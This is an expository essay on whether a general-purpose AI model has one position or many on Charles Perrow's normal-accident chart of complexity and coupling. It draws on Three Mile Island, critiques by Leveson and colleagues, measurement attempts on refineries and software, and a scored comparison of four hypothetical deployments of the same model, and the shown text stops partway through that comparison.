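# Whether a general-purpose AI model has one position on Perrow's chart or many

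## Perrow's chart and what it measures

Charles Perrow, an organisational sociologist at Yale University, set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies* to explain why some technologies have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In the book, he placed about two dozen industries and organisations, from nuclear plants to the post office, on a chart with two axes. One axis runs from linear to complex and describes how the parts of a system affect each other. The other runs from loose to tight coupling and describes how fast and how surely trouble in one part reaches the rest. Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

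Perrow did not put artificial intelligence, or even software, on his chart, as the magazine Reason has pointed out, but writers on AI safety have applied his theory to AI. General-purpose models, which are AI models that can do many kinds of task, are hard to place because companies build the same model into thousands of products, some trivial and some not. The model might have one position on the chart or many, or only the systems built with it might have positions. The answer depends largely on what Perrow was placing and what his two axes measure.

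### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had given industrial accidents no thought until a US government commission asked him to help investigate the partial meltdown of 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In its final report, the commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow disagreed, writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). According to the summary of his *Normal accidents*, he then looked for a coherent theory of accidents, found none in engineering or social science, and set out to create one.

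The theory separates two kinds of accident. Both begin with something breaking, as Ohio University's *Book Review* explains. In a component failure accident, one or more components fail and the consequences follow a sequence that designers anticipated. In a system accident, which Perrow also called a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated and that trained operators cannot understand in time.

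The failures at Three Mile Island were small. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from some seals and probably caused a false signal, which stopped two pumps in the secondary cooling system, the loop that carries heat away from the reactor's own water. Emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the lights that would have shown they were closed. As heat and pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened to release the pressure and then stuck open. The control panel showed it as shut because the light indicated only that the signal to close had been sent. According to Ohio University, all four failures came within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the reactor's cooling water.

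The operators then cut back the emergency water supply to the core, as they had been trained to do, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow adds in his 2001 encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, that the staff would have handled any of the four failures easily if it had come alone, and that three of them had happened before. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same cut eighteen months earlier, with the same kind of valve stuck open. That reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity, according to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and its core was not damaged.

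Perrow called system accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system is built. The word misleads people, since he thought these accidents were rare: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." According to Ohio University's review, US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow counted about a tenth of these as accidents, and perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of those as system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all harmless to the public.

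Some of the worst disasters of the period do not qualify as normal accidents. Perrow attributed Chernobyl, the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle and the gas release at Bhopal, which killed thousands, to large and avoidable mistakes. A system's position on the chart therefore shows how prone it is to one kind of accident. It is a poor guide to how dangerous the system is overall, and a system in a "safe" corner can still kill many people.

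### Parts, units, subsystems and systems

Calling something a system accident requires deciding what the system is. Perrow described a plant at four levels. A part is a single item, such as a valve. A unit is a collection of parts that does one job, such as a steam generator. A subsystem combines several units. The secondary cooling system, for example, includes the steam generator, pumps, piping and water purification equipment. The system is the whole plant, with perhaps one or two dozen subsystems.

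Perrow used these levels to distinguish incidents from accidents. He called an event an incident if the damage stays within a part or a unit, even if the plant has to shut down for a while, and an accident if it reaches a subsystem or the whole system. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021) quotes his definition, which refers to "damage to a defined system", so someone has to draw the system's boundary first. If the boundary were drawn elsewhere, the same broken pump might count as an accident instead of an incident.

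The systems on Charles Perrow's chart include people as well as machines. A miner may count as a part and a reactor operator as a subsystem, while the population downwind is outside the system. The 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* lists six kinds of component that can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment.

### The first axis: linear and complex interactions

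An interaction is linear, in Perrow's sense, if it belongs to the expected sequence of production, or if people can at least see it coming. When a crane's cable fails above a boiler, nobody planned for the load to fall, but the crane operator knows what will happen next. An interaction is complex if it is unplanned or unfamiliar, and people either cannot see it or cannot immediately understand it.

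Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells Perrow's everyday example of a bad morning, in which someone has to get to a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys end up locked inside, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each problem is trivial, and each had a backup. A cracked coffee pot and a bus strike are unconnected on most mornings, and nobody would think to plan for them together.

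Complex systems have six marks, and Three Mile Island illustrates several of them:

- **Proximity.** Components that have nothing to do with each other in production sit close together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to fall where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped through to the engine room, evaporated in the heat and exploded.
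- **Common-mode connections.** One component serves several others, so its failure disturbs them all at once. A heat exchanger that uses waste heat from one process to warm another saves fuel, but when it fails the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together.
- **Unfamiliar feedback loops.** An effect comes back round to its own cause by a route that nobody had in mind. Steam bubbles in the reactor core weakened the cooling, which heated the fuel, which made more steam.
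- **Many controls that interact.** Adding emergency water cooled the core. It also threatened to fill the pressurizer, a tank that needs some steam in it to absorb shocks, and this was the danger the operators were trying to avoid.
- **Indirect information.** Operators have to infer what they cannot measure. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the core.
- **Limited understanding.** People know that a process works without knowing quite why. At one chemical plant the start-up procedure told operators to judge fuel pressure by a temperature reading, and engineers learned only after an accident that over part of the range the two did not move together.

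Perrow's 2001 article lists eight marks of complexity, adding interconnected subsystems and limited substitutions. Substitution also appears on the coupling axis, so the two axes are less separate than they look when drawn at right angles.

This has little to do with size or sophistication. Perrow called universities complex and the production of F-16 fighter planes linear, though "anything but simple". Complexity is also a matter of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, and according to Ohio University, in the systems most prone to system accidents perhaps 90 per cent are linear instead of 99.

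### The second axis: tight and loose coupling

Coupling concerns whether people have time to think and anything to fall back on after something goes wrong. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives six contrasts between tight and loose coupling.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Order of steps | Fixed | People can change it |
| Ways to reach the goal | One | Several |
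| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Some to spare |
| Buffers and backups | Only what designers built in | Others may turn up by luck |
| Substitutes for supplies, equipment and staff | Few, and planned in advance | People can improvise them |

A university degree has both tightly and loosely coupled parts. The courses in a student's main subject are fairly tightly coupled because each level requires the one before it, so a failed exam in the first year can delay all the later courses. The general courses outside the subject are loosely coupled because a student can take them in almost any order, and if one is full there is usually another.

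Perrow wrote in 1981 that the steam generators in the Three Mile Island design could boil dry in two or three minutes if their water supply stopped, compared with 15 minutes in one competing design and 30 in another. The coupling was tight but not total. During the accident, the staff used two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core. One soon failed, and the other ran for days.

### The four corners

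The two axes form four quadrants. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so when part of it fails, people understand what is happening but cannot stop the failure from spreading. The post office is linear and loosely coupled, so its failures are easy to understand and contain. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its departments and committees affect each other in unplanned ways, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. System accidents belong in this quadrant because failures interact in ways that operators do not understand and spread before the operators can work out what is happening.

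If a system in that corner could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow recommended abandoning it, scaling it back sharply, or redesigning it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He did not believe that trying harder would be enough. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find this too pessimistic in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Other criticism concerns the chart itself.

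A system's position on the chart can change. Better organisation, separation rules and narrow air lanes made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled than it had been. Perrow also described a shift within a single voyage. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, short of time to catch a tide, took a more direct route through the Scilly Islands and ran aground. Perrow wrote that the pressure to save time had brought subsystems closer together and reduced the slack, which moved the system towards the complex, tightly coupled corner. If one decision on one voyage can shift a position, the chart can show differences between two uses of the same equipment as well as between industries.

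### Why both axes describe systems

On page 4 of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow calls interactive complexity "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". An isolated part cannot have coupling either, because coupling describes how trouble in one part reaches another. A relief valve on a shelf, for example, has no position on the chart. Once installed in a reactor, it contributes to the reactor's position, and how much it contributes depends on what it connects to and what the operators can see of it.

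One of Perrow's cases shows that the harm from a failed part can depend more on the system around it than on the part itself. NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, had a device that continually sent test messages to confirm that its lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and turned the zero into a 2, and bomber crews started their engines. If the test messages had looked nothing like warnings, the same fault would have been a nuisance. NORAD afterwards changed the system around the chip by giving the messages a different format and installing monitors to show what it was actually sending.

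Perrow added on page 78 that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, not systems themselves. Placing a system on the chart therefore means summarising many interactions, and the summary depends on which ones a person counts. This weakens the case for reserving the chart for whole systems, since the parts of a steam generator also interact. Perrow treated the generator as a unit because he was studying the plant, but an engineer studying steam generators could reasonably treat it as a system.

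### Models, deployments and integrated systems

The same choice of level comes up with AI, where people often say "the AI" without specifying what they mean. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the line between a model and a system was often unclear. They propose that a model consists of its parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and whatever connects them. A company's standing instructions for a model are part of the system, as is a database that the model uses.

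The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. Recital 97 of the Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

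A deployment is a model in one particular use, together with its instructions, tools, permissions and data, and the people who check its work. The definition includes people and instructions much as Perrow counted operators and procedures among a plant's components. An integrated system is the larger organisation, plant or service that the deployment belongs to. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that this larger system matters because a human organisation deploys every AI system, and in high-risk uses the combination of the two has to be reliable.

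Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters, and a school uses the same model to comment on essays. The hospital's deployment includes the model, the hospital's instructions, the model's access to patient records, and the doctor who reads each letter before it goes out. The integrated system is the whole hospital, including the wards and the pharmacy. On Perrow's levels, the model would be something like a unit, the deployment a subsystem, and the hospital the system. The fit is loose because a unit such as a steam generator serves one plant, whereas thousands of organisations use the model at the same time.

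A general-purpose model might have a single position on Perrow's chart wherever people use it. In the literature, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy come closest to this view in *Artificial Intelligence accidents waiting to happen?* (2023), which applies Perrow's framework to AI as a whole. They argue that AI systems are already highly complex, that coupling will tighten as different algorithms start to interact directly, and that a normal accident is only a matter of time. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises a 2018 argument by Maas that even narrow AI applications are prone to normal accidents, partly because they are opaque and interact at high speed.

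A model could well remain opaque in every deployment, which would fix at least part of its position on the complexity axis. Coupling is harder to treat as fixed, because Bianchi and colleagues derive it from connections between systems, which no model has by itself.

Another answer is that the model has many positions, one for each deployment. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lends some support to this view. It treats AI as a component of a larger system, which operators understand less well as the component becomes more complex and its role broader. A model's role differs between deployments, so its position should too. On this view, it makes sense to ask how widely a model's positions vary.

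The model itself may have no position, and only deployments and integrated systems may have one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) supports this view by drawing on systems safety, an engineering discipline that defines hazards as states of a system and traces accidents to combinations of factors. Sun and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the capacity to act "resides in the system, not in the model". Page 4 of Perrow's book also supports this answer over the others. But a model that misreads a certain kind of instruction may do so in both the hospital and the school, and anyone who says the model has no position still needs somewhere to record the shared flaw.

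## How the choice of unit changes a placement

The problem of what to place on the chart predates general-purpose models. Perrow placed whole industries by his own judgement, and his entries are of very different kinds. The version of the chart in his 2001 article includes physical objects (dams, aircraft), activities (mining, rail transport), types of organisation (universities, junior colleges), and one type of event ("nuclear weapons accidents"). Some entries also fall within others, as assembly-line production does within "most manufacturing".

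### Aircraft and airways

On Perrow's chart, aircraft are in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant. Airways, the system of routes and controllers that aircraft use, are near the centre. Since aircraft are part of the airways, a part can evidently be more complex and more tightly coupled than the system around it.

Aircraft and airways can have different positions on Perrow's chart because the two entries describe different interactions, so neither position can be worked out from the other. Inside an aircraft, coupling concerns how a fault in one component reaches the others, and a crew in the air cannot stop to look for the cause. In the airways, coupling concerns how trouble on one aircraft reaches other aircraft, and controllers slow this down by keeping them far apart.

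Perrow wrote that his theory suits "single systems", such as an aeroplane or a chemical plant, whose parts are hard-wired together, and that one system may be only loosely coupled to the next. His example was the start of 2000, when people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would bring down one service after another. There were many failures, but they stayed separate, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

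A wider boundary can also move a placement back towards the dangerous corner, where systems are complex and tightly coupled. The same article opens with a list of such systems, which includes "the air transport system with weather information, traffic control and airfields". That is a larger unit than the airways, and Perrow did not explain how the list and the chart fit together. The difference may just be loose wording.

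The choice of unit can even change how an accident is classified. Perrow describes a study by the sociologist Lee Clarke of an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York, that was contaminated with dioxins. Perrow calls the contamination a simple component failure accident. But the organisations that responded fought over its cause, how to define the risk, and who should control the clean-up, and their failures led to more failures. He concluded that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. So Binghamton was a component failure accident if the unit is the building, but close to a system accident if the unit is the group of organisations that responded.

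### The footnote on page 97

Perrow himself recognized a more basic objection to his placements. In a footnote on page 97 of the 1999 edition, he admits that he may have "inferred" them "from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". In his example, someone who sees that air traffic control causes few accidents may decide that it cannot be very complex or tightly coupled, and then look for evidence. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues quote the footnote in full in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009).

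This would make the theory circular. The chart is supposed to explain why some systems have more system accidents than others, and it cannot do so if the accidents determined the systems' positions. Perrow saw no way to avoid the problem, because he had developed the scheme by studying the same systems he then placed. He suggested testing the scheme on systems he had not studied, collecting data with more rigorous concepts, and trying different placements for the systems already on the chart.

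### Classifying designs instead of industries

Leveson and colleagues argue that the industry was the wrong unit. Their argument starts with a mismatch between the chart and accident records. If Perrow were right, they say, industries in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant should have more accidents than the others. Yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and commercial aircraft have very few accidents. Manufacturing is in the lowest quadrant, although oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates, and mining is fairly low on the chart despite its long record of deaths.

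Only some of these examples count against Perrow. He listed chemical plants separately and classed them as complex and tightly coupled, so he would expect them to have accidents. The two sides disagree about what "manufacturing" includes. Mining is also a weak counterexample. Perrow accepted that linear industries have plenty of accidents but held that most are preventable component failures, so an industry's total number of accidents cannot test a claim about system accidents.

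Nuclear weapons and airliners are harder for Perrow to explain. He could argue that normal accidents are rare, and *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that a past without one never rules out one in the future. This defends the placement of nuclear weapons, but it also means that no number of safe years could show the placement to be wrong.

Leveson and colleagues also object that the chart leaves out the hazard, the event or condition people want to avoid. They define risk as the likelihood of an event combined with its consequences, and the chart deals only with likelihood. Perrow associated high-risk systems with processes that transform materials rather than assemble them. Bakeries transform materials too, and he explained their safety by saying their interactions are linear. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery could have complex interactions and still be safe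 from explosions, because transforming materials is dangerous only if it can release a lot of energy or something toxic.

Perrow used the potential for catastrophe to decide which systems he wanted to abandon, but he assessed it separately from complexity and coupling, and it often depends on things outside the plant. According to his 2001 article, a chemical disaster needs a large release, the right wind or a spark, people living nearby, and no warning. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, so few workers were there and most of the townspeople were out shopping. After the Bhopal disaster, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions were missing. An engineer assessing the hazard therefore has to look at the plant together with the town, even if the plant alone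 is enough for judging complexity and coupling.

A hospital's and a school's deployments of the same general-purpose model could be equally complex and equally tightly coupled, but a wrong dose in a discharge letter can kill someone, unlike a wrong comment on an essay.

The third objection of Leveson and colleagues is the most relevant to the choice of unit. Perrow gave all the systems in an industry the same complexity and coupling, and they say this is "simply untrue" of the designs engineers build. For example, Perrow put space missions in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant, although spacecraft designers choose conservative, loosely coupled designs. Engineers also distinguish several types of coupling, such as coupling through time, control or data, and protect against each differently.

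A natural process is different from the system that people build to use it. A nuclear reaction may have many of the features that Perrow associated with tight coupling, but nuclear plants do not necessarily all have them to the same degree. Leveson and colleagues suspect that he was misled by the US nuclear industry, where the authorities had historically mandated one basic design. To avoid the circularity in his footnote, they propose classifying systems by their engineered design and observing the interactions and coupling in that design directly.

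### Air traffic control

Air traffic control is the main example. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, and each flight into phases such as take-off, cruising and arrival. The sectors and phases interact only at a few controlled points, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to the next. Different kinds of flight use different parts of the airspace. Controllers keep enough distance between aircraft to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous, and devices on board warn pilots who come too close to another aircraft or to the ground.

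These features affect both of Perrow's axes. The divisions mainly reduce complexity, because they limit which aircraft and controllers can affect each other. The distances mainly loosen the coupling, because they give people time to respond. A system with the same task that packed aircraft more closely and handled more traffic would sit somewhere else on the chart.

This agrees with Perrow's remark, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that redesign had moved air traffic control on both axes. But Leveson and colleagues call the system loosely coupled, while Perrow's 2001 article says only that the changes decoupled it "somewhat".

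In his footnote, Perrow also used air traffic control to illustrate circular reasoning. The design features that Leveson and colleagues list are a reason to place it outside the dangerous corner without looking at its accident record. Their method supports his placement here with better evidence.

The placement of air traffic control on Perrow's chart determines whether its safety record counts for or against his theory. Other researchers, studying what they called high reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with very few accidents, cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers against Perrow as proof that complex, tightly coupled systems can be safe. Dulac and colleagues answer that neither system is complex or tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions, so their safety seems to support him.

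### How far design can loosen a process

Perrow agreed that design can move a system on the chart. He noted that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine it replaced, and that almost all systems that started in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant have become more linear or more loosely coupled. But he doubted that every system could do so. Some processes need complex interactions to work, and others have them because they save money.

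Perrow's comparison of nuclear reactors supports both sides. He wrote that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The United States took its design from the navy, whose reactors were smaller and did not have to produce a large output continuously, and scaled it up to make electricity more cheaply. Designs within one industry clearly differ, as Leveson and colleagues say, but a company under pressure to produce cheap power may reject the safer design because it is less efficient.

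Physics also limits how much the choice of unit can change a placement. The three reactor designs that Perrow compared in 1981 gave operators very different amounts of time before the steam generators boiled dry, and a single point on the chart for all three hides this difference. But none of these plants could wait until the next day, as a post office can, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down.

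Perrow still held this view much later. In *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, in The Montreal Review, he writes that existing nuclear plants could not be broken into modules or decentralised. He limits the claim to existing plants, which leaves open whether a different reactor design could be modular or decentralised.

Leveson and colleagues accept that linear, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may fail to do the job acceptably. Dulac and colleagues are more hopeful, writing that simpler, decoupled designs "can usually achieve the same basic goals". Analysts have to settle this separately for each process. An industry is a reasonable unit if physics or cost pushes all its designs towards the same part of the chart, as may be true of large power reactors. If designers have more freedom, as they do with air traffic control, the industry is a poor guide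 to where a given system belongs.

### Measuring refineries one by one

Classifying designs requires a way to measure them, which Perrow did not provide. *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (Sammarco, 2003) quotes Kates's 1986 complaint that the lack of clear criteria made Perrow's examples seem "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective". Few people tried to develop such criteria. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984.

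Frederick Wolf made one of the first attempts in a dissertation of 2000 on 36 petroleum refineries, covering the years 1992 to 1997. As Sammarco explains, Wolf described each refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. The points where they connect are called nodes, and at each node the staff monitor or control parameters such as temperature, pressure and flow. Wolf counted the states that each parameter could be in and multiplied all the counts together:

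C = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of parameter k at node j in process i, and C is the largest number of states the whole refinery could be in. If a node has two parameters, temperature and pressure, and each can be low, normal or high, the node has nine possible states. Two such nodes have 81 and three have 729, so the index rises quickly as a refinery grows.

Wolf measured coupling by the type of manufacturing process. He classed continuous processes as tightly coupled because they run in a fixed order with little slack, and batch and semi-continuous processes as less tightly coupled because their timing and order are more flexible. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, and more fires and explosions. Perrow welcomed a version of this work by Wolf and a co-author, writing that it measured the two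 axes effectively and supported his theory.

The result is encouraging for the theory, but the index does not quite measure what Perrow meant by complexity. It counts possible states, whereas he meant interactions that people do not expect or cannot understand. He also said that a complex system need not have many components. A large refinery gets a high score and also has more equipment that can leak, so size may explain part of the link with accidents. The measure of coupling is a judgement about a type of process, like Perrow's judgements about industries. Sammarco adds that the index was made for refineries and cannot be used to compare them with anything else.

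Wolf's study of 36 refineries gives fairly clear evidence that an industry is too coarse a unit for identifying which refineries are most at risk of accidents. If refineries had an entry on Perrow's chart, all 36 would share one point, but Wolf found that they differed in complexity and coupling, and that these differences went along with differences in their accidents.

*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), a later study, suggests that the engineered design is not quite the right unit either. It covered 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. This fits Perrow's definition, in which slack in supplies, equipment and staff helps make coupling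 loose. Two refineries with the same design can differ in coupling if one has cut its maintenance crew.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 refineries over those five years, controlled for complexity and coupling and still found the relationship with releases. It also found a relationship between available resources and injury rates. Capital spending on health, safety and the environment had no significant relationship with either outcome, which surprised the researchers.

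An aircraft carrier's position on Perrow's chart can also change without any change of budget. Dulac and colleagues point out that in peacetime a carrier can delay or cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In war it has to launch and recover aircraft quickly, so the same ship with the same equipment has less slack. Dulac and colleagues could find no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war. But by Perrow's definition, the carrier is more tightly coupled in war, so its position doesn't depend on its design alone.

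### Measuring a computer system

The refinery index cannot be applied to software, which Perrow's 1999 edition listed among the new or neglected areas for his theory. John Sammarco, an electrical engineer who worked on mine safety for the US government, tried to measure a computer system's complexity from its requirements, before anyone had written the program. His 2005 paper, *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, represents the requirements as a graph in which each box is a variable, such as a sensor reading or the brightness of a lamp, and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another.

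One of his measures is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the graph. For a connected graph, it equals the number of arrows minus the number of boxes, plus two. Four boxes in a row have three arrows between them, so the result is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Another of his examples has four boxes and seven arrows, so the result is 5.

Sammarco tested 15 measures on a simulated system for controlling office lights. He made a complex and a simple version, and 32 volunteers carried out three sets of tasks with each. They then rated the system from 1 to 5 for how predictable it was, how easily they could see what it was doing, and how usable it was. He discarded the answers of four people who had given almost everything top marks. The median rating for predictability was between 2.4 and 2.7 for the complex version, depending on the task, and between 4.3 and 5 for the simple one.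 Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings, and a form of cyclomatic complexity correlated most strongly.

This experiment comes closer than Wolf's index to Perrow's idea of complexity, because it tests whether people can follow what the system is doing. It is also much smaller, covering three of Perrow's 13 marks of complexity and coupling in only one system, and most of the volunteers had technical jobs. The experiment involved no accidents, so it cannot show that systems with high scores are more dangerous.

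The formula makes it easy to see how much the score depends on the unit. An engineer could draw the four boxes that scored 5 as a single box and leave out the arrows inside it. The score would then be 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, the same as the simple chain's, although the software had not changed.

### Component failures and interaction failures

The difference between a component failure and a system accident is also less firm than Perrow's account suggests if an engineer can choose how to divide a system. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin argued this in a 1999 report on classifying the causes of aviation accidents. His main example is the Airbus A320, which has seven flight control computers. Two of them, called ELACs, normally control the elevators and ailerons, which tilt the aircraft up or down and roll it from side to side.

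Suppose the two ELACs are each waiting for a message from the other, so neither sends one and both wait forever. Each computer is working as designed, so an investigator who counts them as two components will call this an interaction failure. An investigator who counts the pair as one component will call it a component failure. The two investigators agree about what happened and disagree only about where one component ends and the next begins.

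A system's boundaries can also change during a flight. If the A320 loses one of its hydraulic systems, some of the computers can no longer move the elevators and others take over. The "elevator control system" then consists of different parts than it did before the failure. Ladkin concluded that engineers should not expect the parts of a system to form a fixed hierarchy, which makes Perrow's four levels of part, unit, subsystem and system harder to apply.

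Connections matter as much as the parts. Ladkin borrows an example of two identical boxes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Each box sends out a zero if it receives a zero, and otherwise does nothing. If the output of each box goes to the input of the other, the pair may pass zeros back and forth for ever or may do nothing, and the description of the boxes does not settle which. If the two inputs are joined to each other, and the two outputs likewise, the pair can only do nothing. The same two boxes make two different systems, so a full list of parts has to include the connection between them. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary on an aviation safety website, applies this idea to Perrow and says that an interface can properly count as a part. Some of his system accidents would then become failures of a component, the interface.

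Even a person can be treated as one unit or several. A pilot who misses a warning has failed as a component of the aircraft, but if the cause was a heart attack, one part of the pilot has disturbed another. Ladkin doubted that any component would remain a single unit under every reasonable way of dividing a system.

He described three common ways of dividing a system. People may follow a chain of causes, group parts by supplier, or keep to the divisions they are used to. In 1998, an Airbus A300 crashed at Taipei after straying from its proper altitude during the approach. An investigator could study the "altitude control system", which would run from the pressure sensors through the cockpit displays to the pilot's eyes, brain and hands, and then through the controls to the elevators. Nobody may have thought of these things as one system before the crash.

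A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculations arranged in layers, each feeding its results to the next. People usually treat the whole network as one part, which is right if they divide systems by supplier, since one company trains the network and delivers it complete. If the hospital's model writes the wrong dose in a discharge letter, treating the network as one part makes this a component failure. A researcher who divides the network into layers may find that every calculation was correct and that the error came from how the results combined, which makes it an interaction failure. Someone who traces the causes through the whole deployment may find that the hospital's instructions and the doctor's notes used different units for the dose, and that the model had no way to detect this.

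All three descriptions could be true of the same letter, but they lead to different placements. Treating the network as one part removes its internal interactions from the count, just as drawing four boxes as one reduced Sammarco's score from 5 to 1. The deployment then looks more linear than it would to someone who looked inside the network. The label "component failure" can also mislead, because in Perrow's theory such an accident follows a sequence that designers anticipated, whereas a network can count as a single failed part even when nobody anticipated how it would fail.

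Ladkin considers a classification useful if its different classes call for different remedies. By that standard, the right way to divide a system into parts depends on who is using the division. The hospital can change the instructions it gives the model, the model's access to records and the checks on each letter, but it cannot change the inside of the network, so it loses little by treating the network as one part. The company that trains the model can change the network itself, and to do that it needs to divide the network into smaller parts.

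## How a deployment sets complexity and coupling

A hospital that deploys a model decides what the model can read and change, and who checks the results. These decisions determine most of the features Perrow used to identify complexity and tight coupling, so the same model can end up at very different points on his chart.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* makes the general case for looking at context first. One of its examples is a phishing email, which tries to lure someone to a harmful web page. The model that writes the email never sees the page, and the text alone could pass for ordinary marketing. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse and contains little about accidents. Keeping one model fixed and changing only what surrounds it helps show whether the argument also holds for accidents.

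### Four deployments of one model

Suppose four organisations use the same general-purpose model, with identical parameters.

- **Deployment A.** An insurance office has the model draft letters. A clerk reads each letter before sending it.
- **Deployment B.** A software company uses the model as a coding agent, which can edit files and run commands as well as write text. The agent works in an isolated copy of the company's program, and a programmer reviews each change before merging it into the live version.
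- **Deployment C.** A smaller company uses the same coding agent but lets it write to the live database, which holds all the customers' records. Nobody has to approve what it does.
- **Deployment D.** An online shop runs several copies of the model. One takes orders, one adjusts the stock and one pays refunds, and each step triggers the next.

The table gives each deployment a 1 for every mark it has and a 0 for every mark it lacks.

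| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marks of complexity** | | | | |
| Unrelated parts close together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Common-mode connections | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar feedback loops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Many controls that interact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indirect information | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limited understanding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Share present* | 1/6 | 2/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| **Marks of tight coupling** | | | | |
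| The process cannot wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed order of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only one way to reach the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Little slack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only built-in buffers and backups | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Few substitutes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Share present* | 0 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |

If S is a deployment, x₁ to x₆ are its scores for complexity, and y₁ to y₆ are its scores for coupling, its position is the pair (I(S), C(S)), where

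I(S) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆) / 6

C(S) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₆) / 6

The complexity and coupling scores each run from 0 to 1. A deployment at (0, 0) is the most linear and loosely coupled the scale allows, and one at (1, 1) is the most complex and tightly coupled, which puts it in the far corner of the dangerous quadrant.

In deployment A, the clerk can see the whole letter, and one letter has no effect on the next. The deployment's only mark of complexity is limited understanding, because nobody can fully explain why the model produced one sentence and not another. All four deployments have this mark, since it comes from the model. Deployment B adds indirect information, because the programmer can read the code but has to infer from tests how it will behave with real customers.

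In deployment C, the agent is no longer isolated. It can reach test data, live records and passwords, even if the task needs only one of them. The whole business also depends on the database, so one fault there disrupts everything at once. In deployment D, the copies handle steps that belong together, so the shop doesn't have the unrelated parts that mark a complex system. But a refund can put an item back in stock, which releases a waiting order, which may end in another refund. The refund limit, the reordering threshold and the prices also affect one another.

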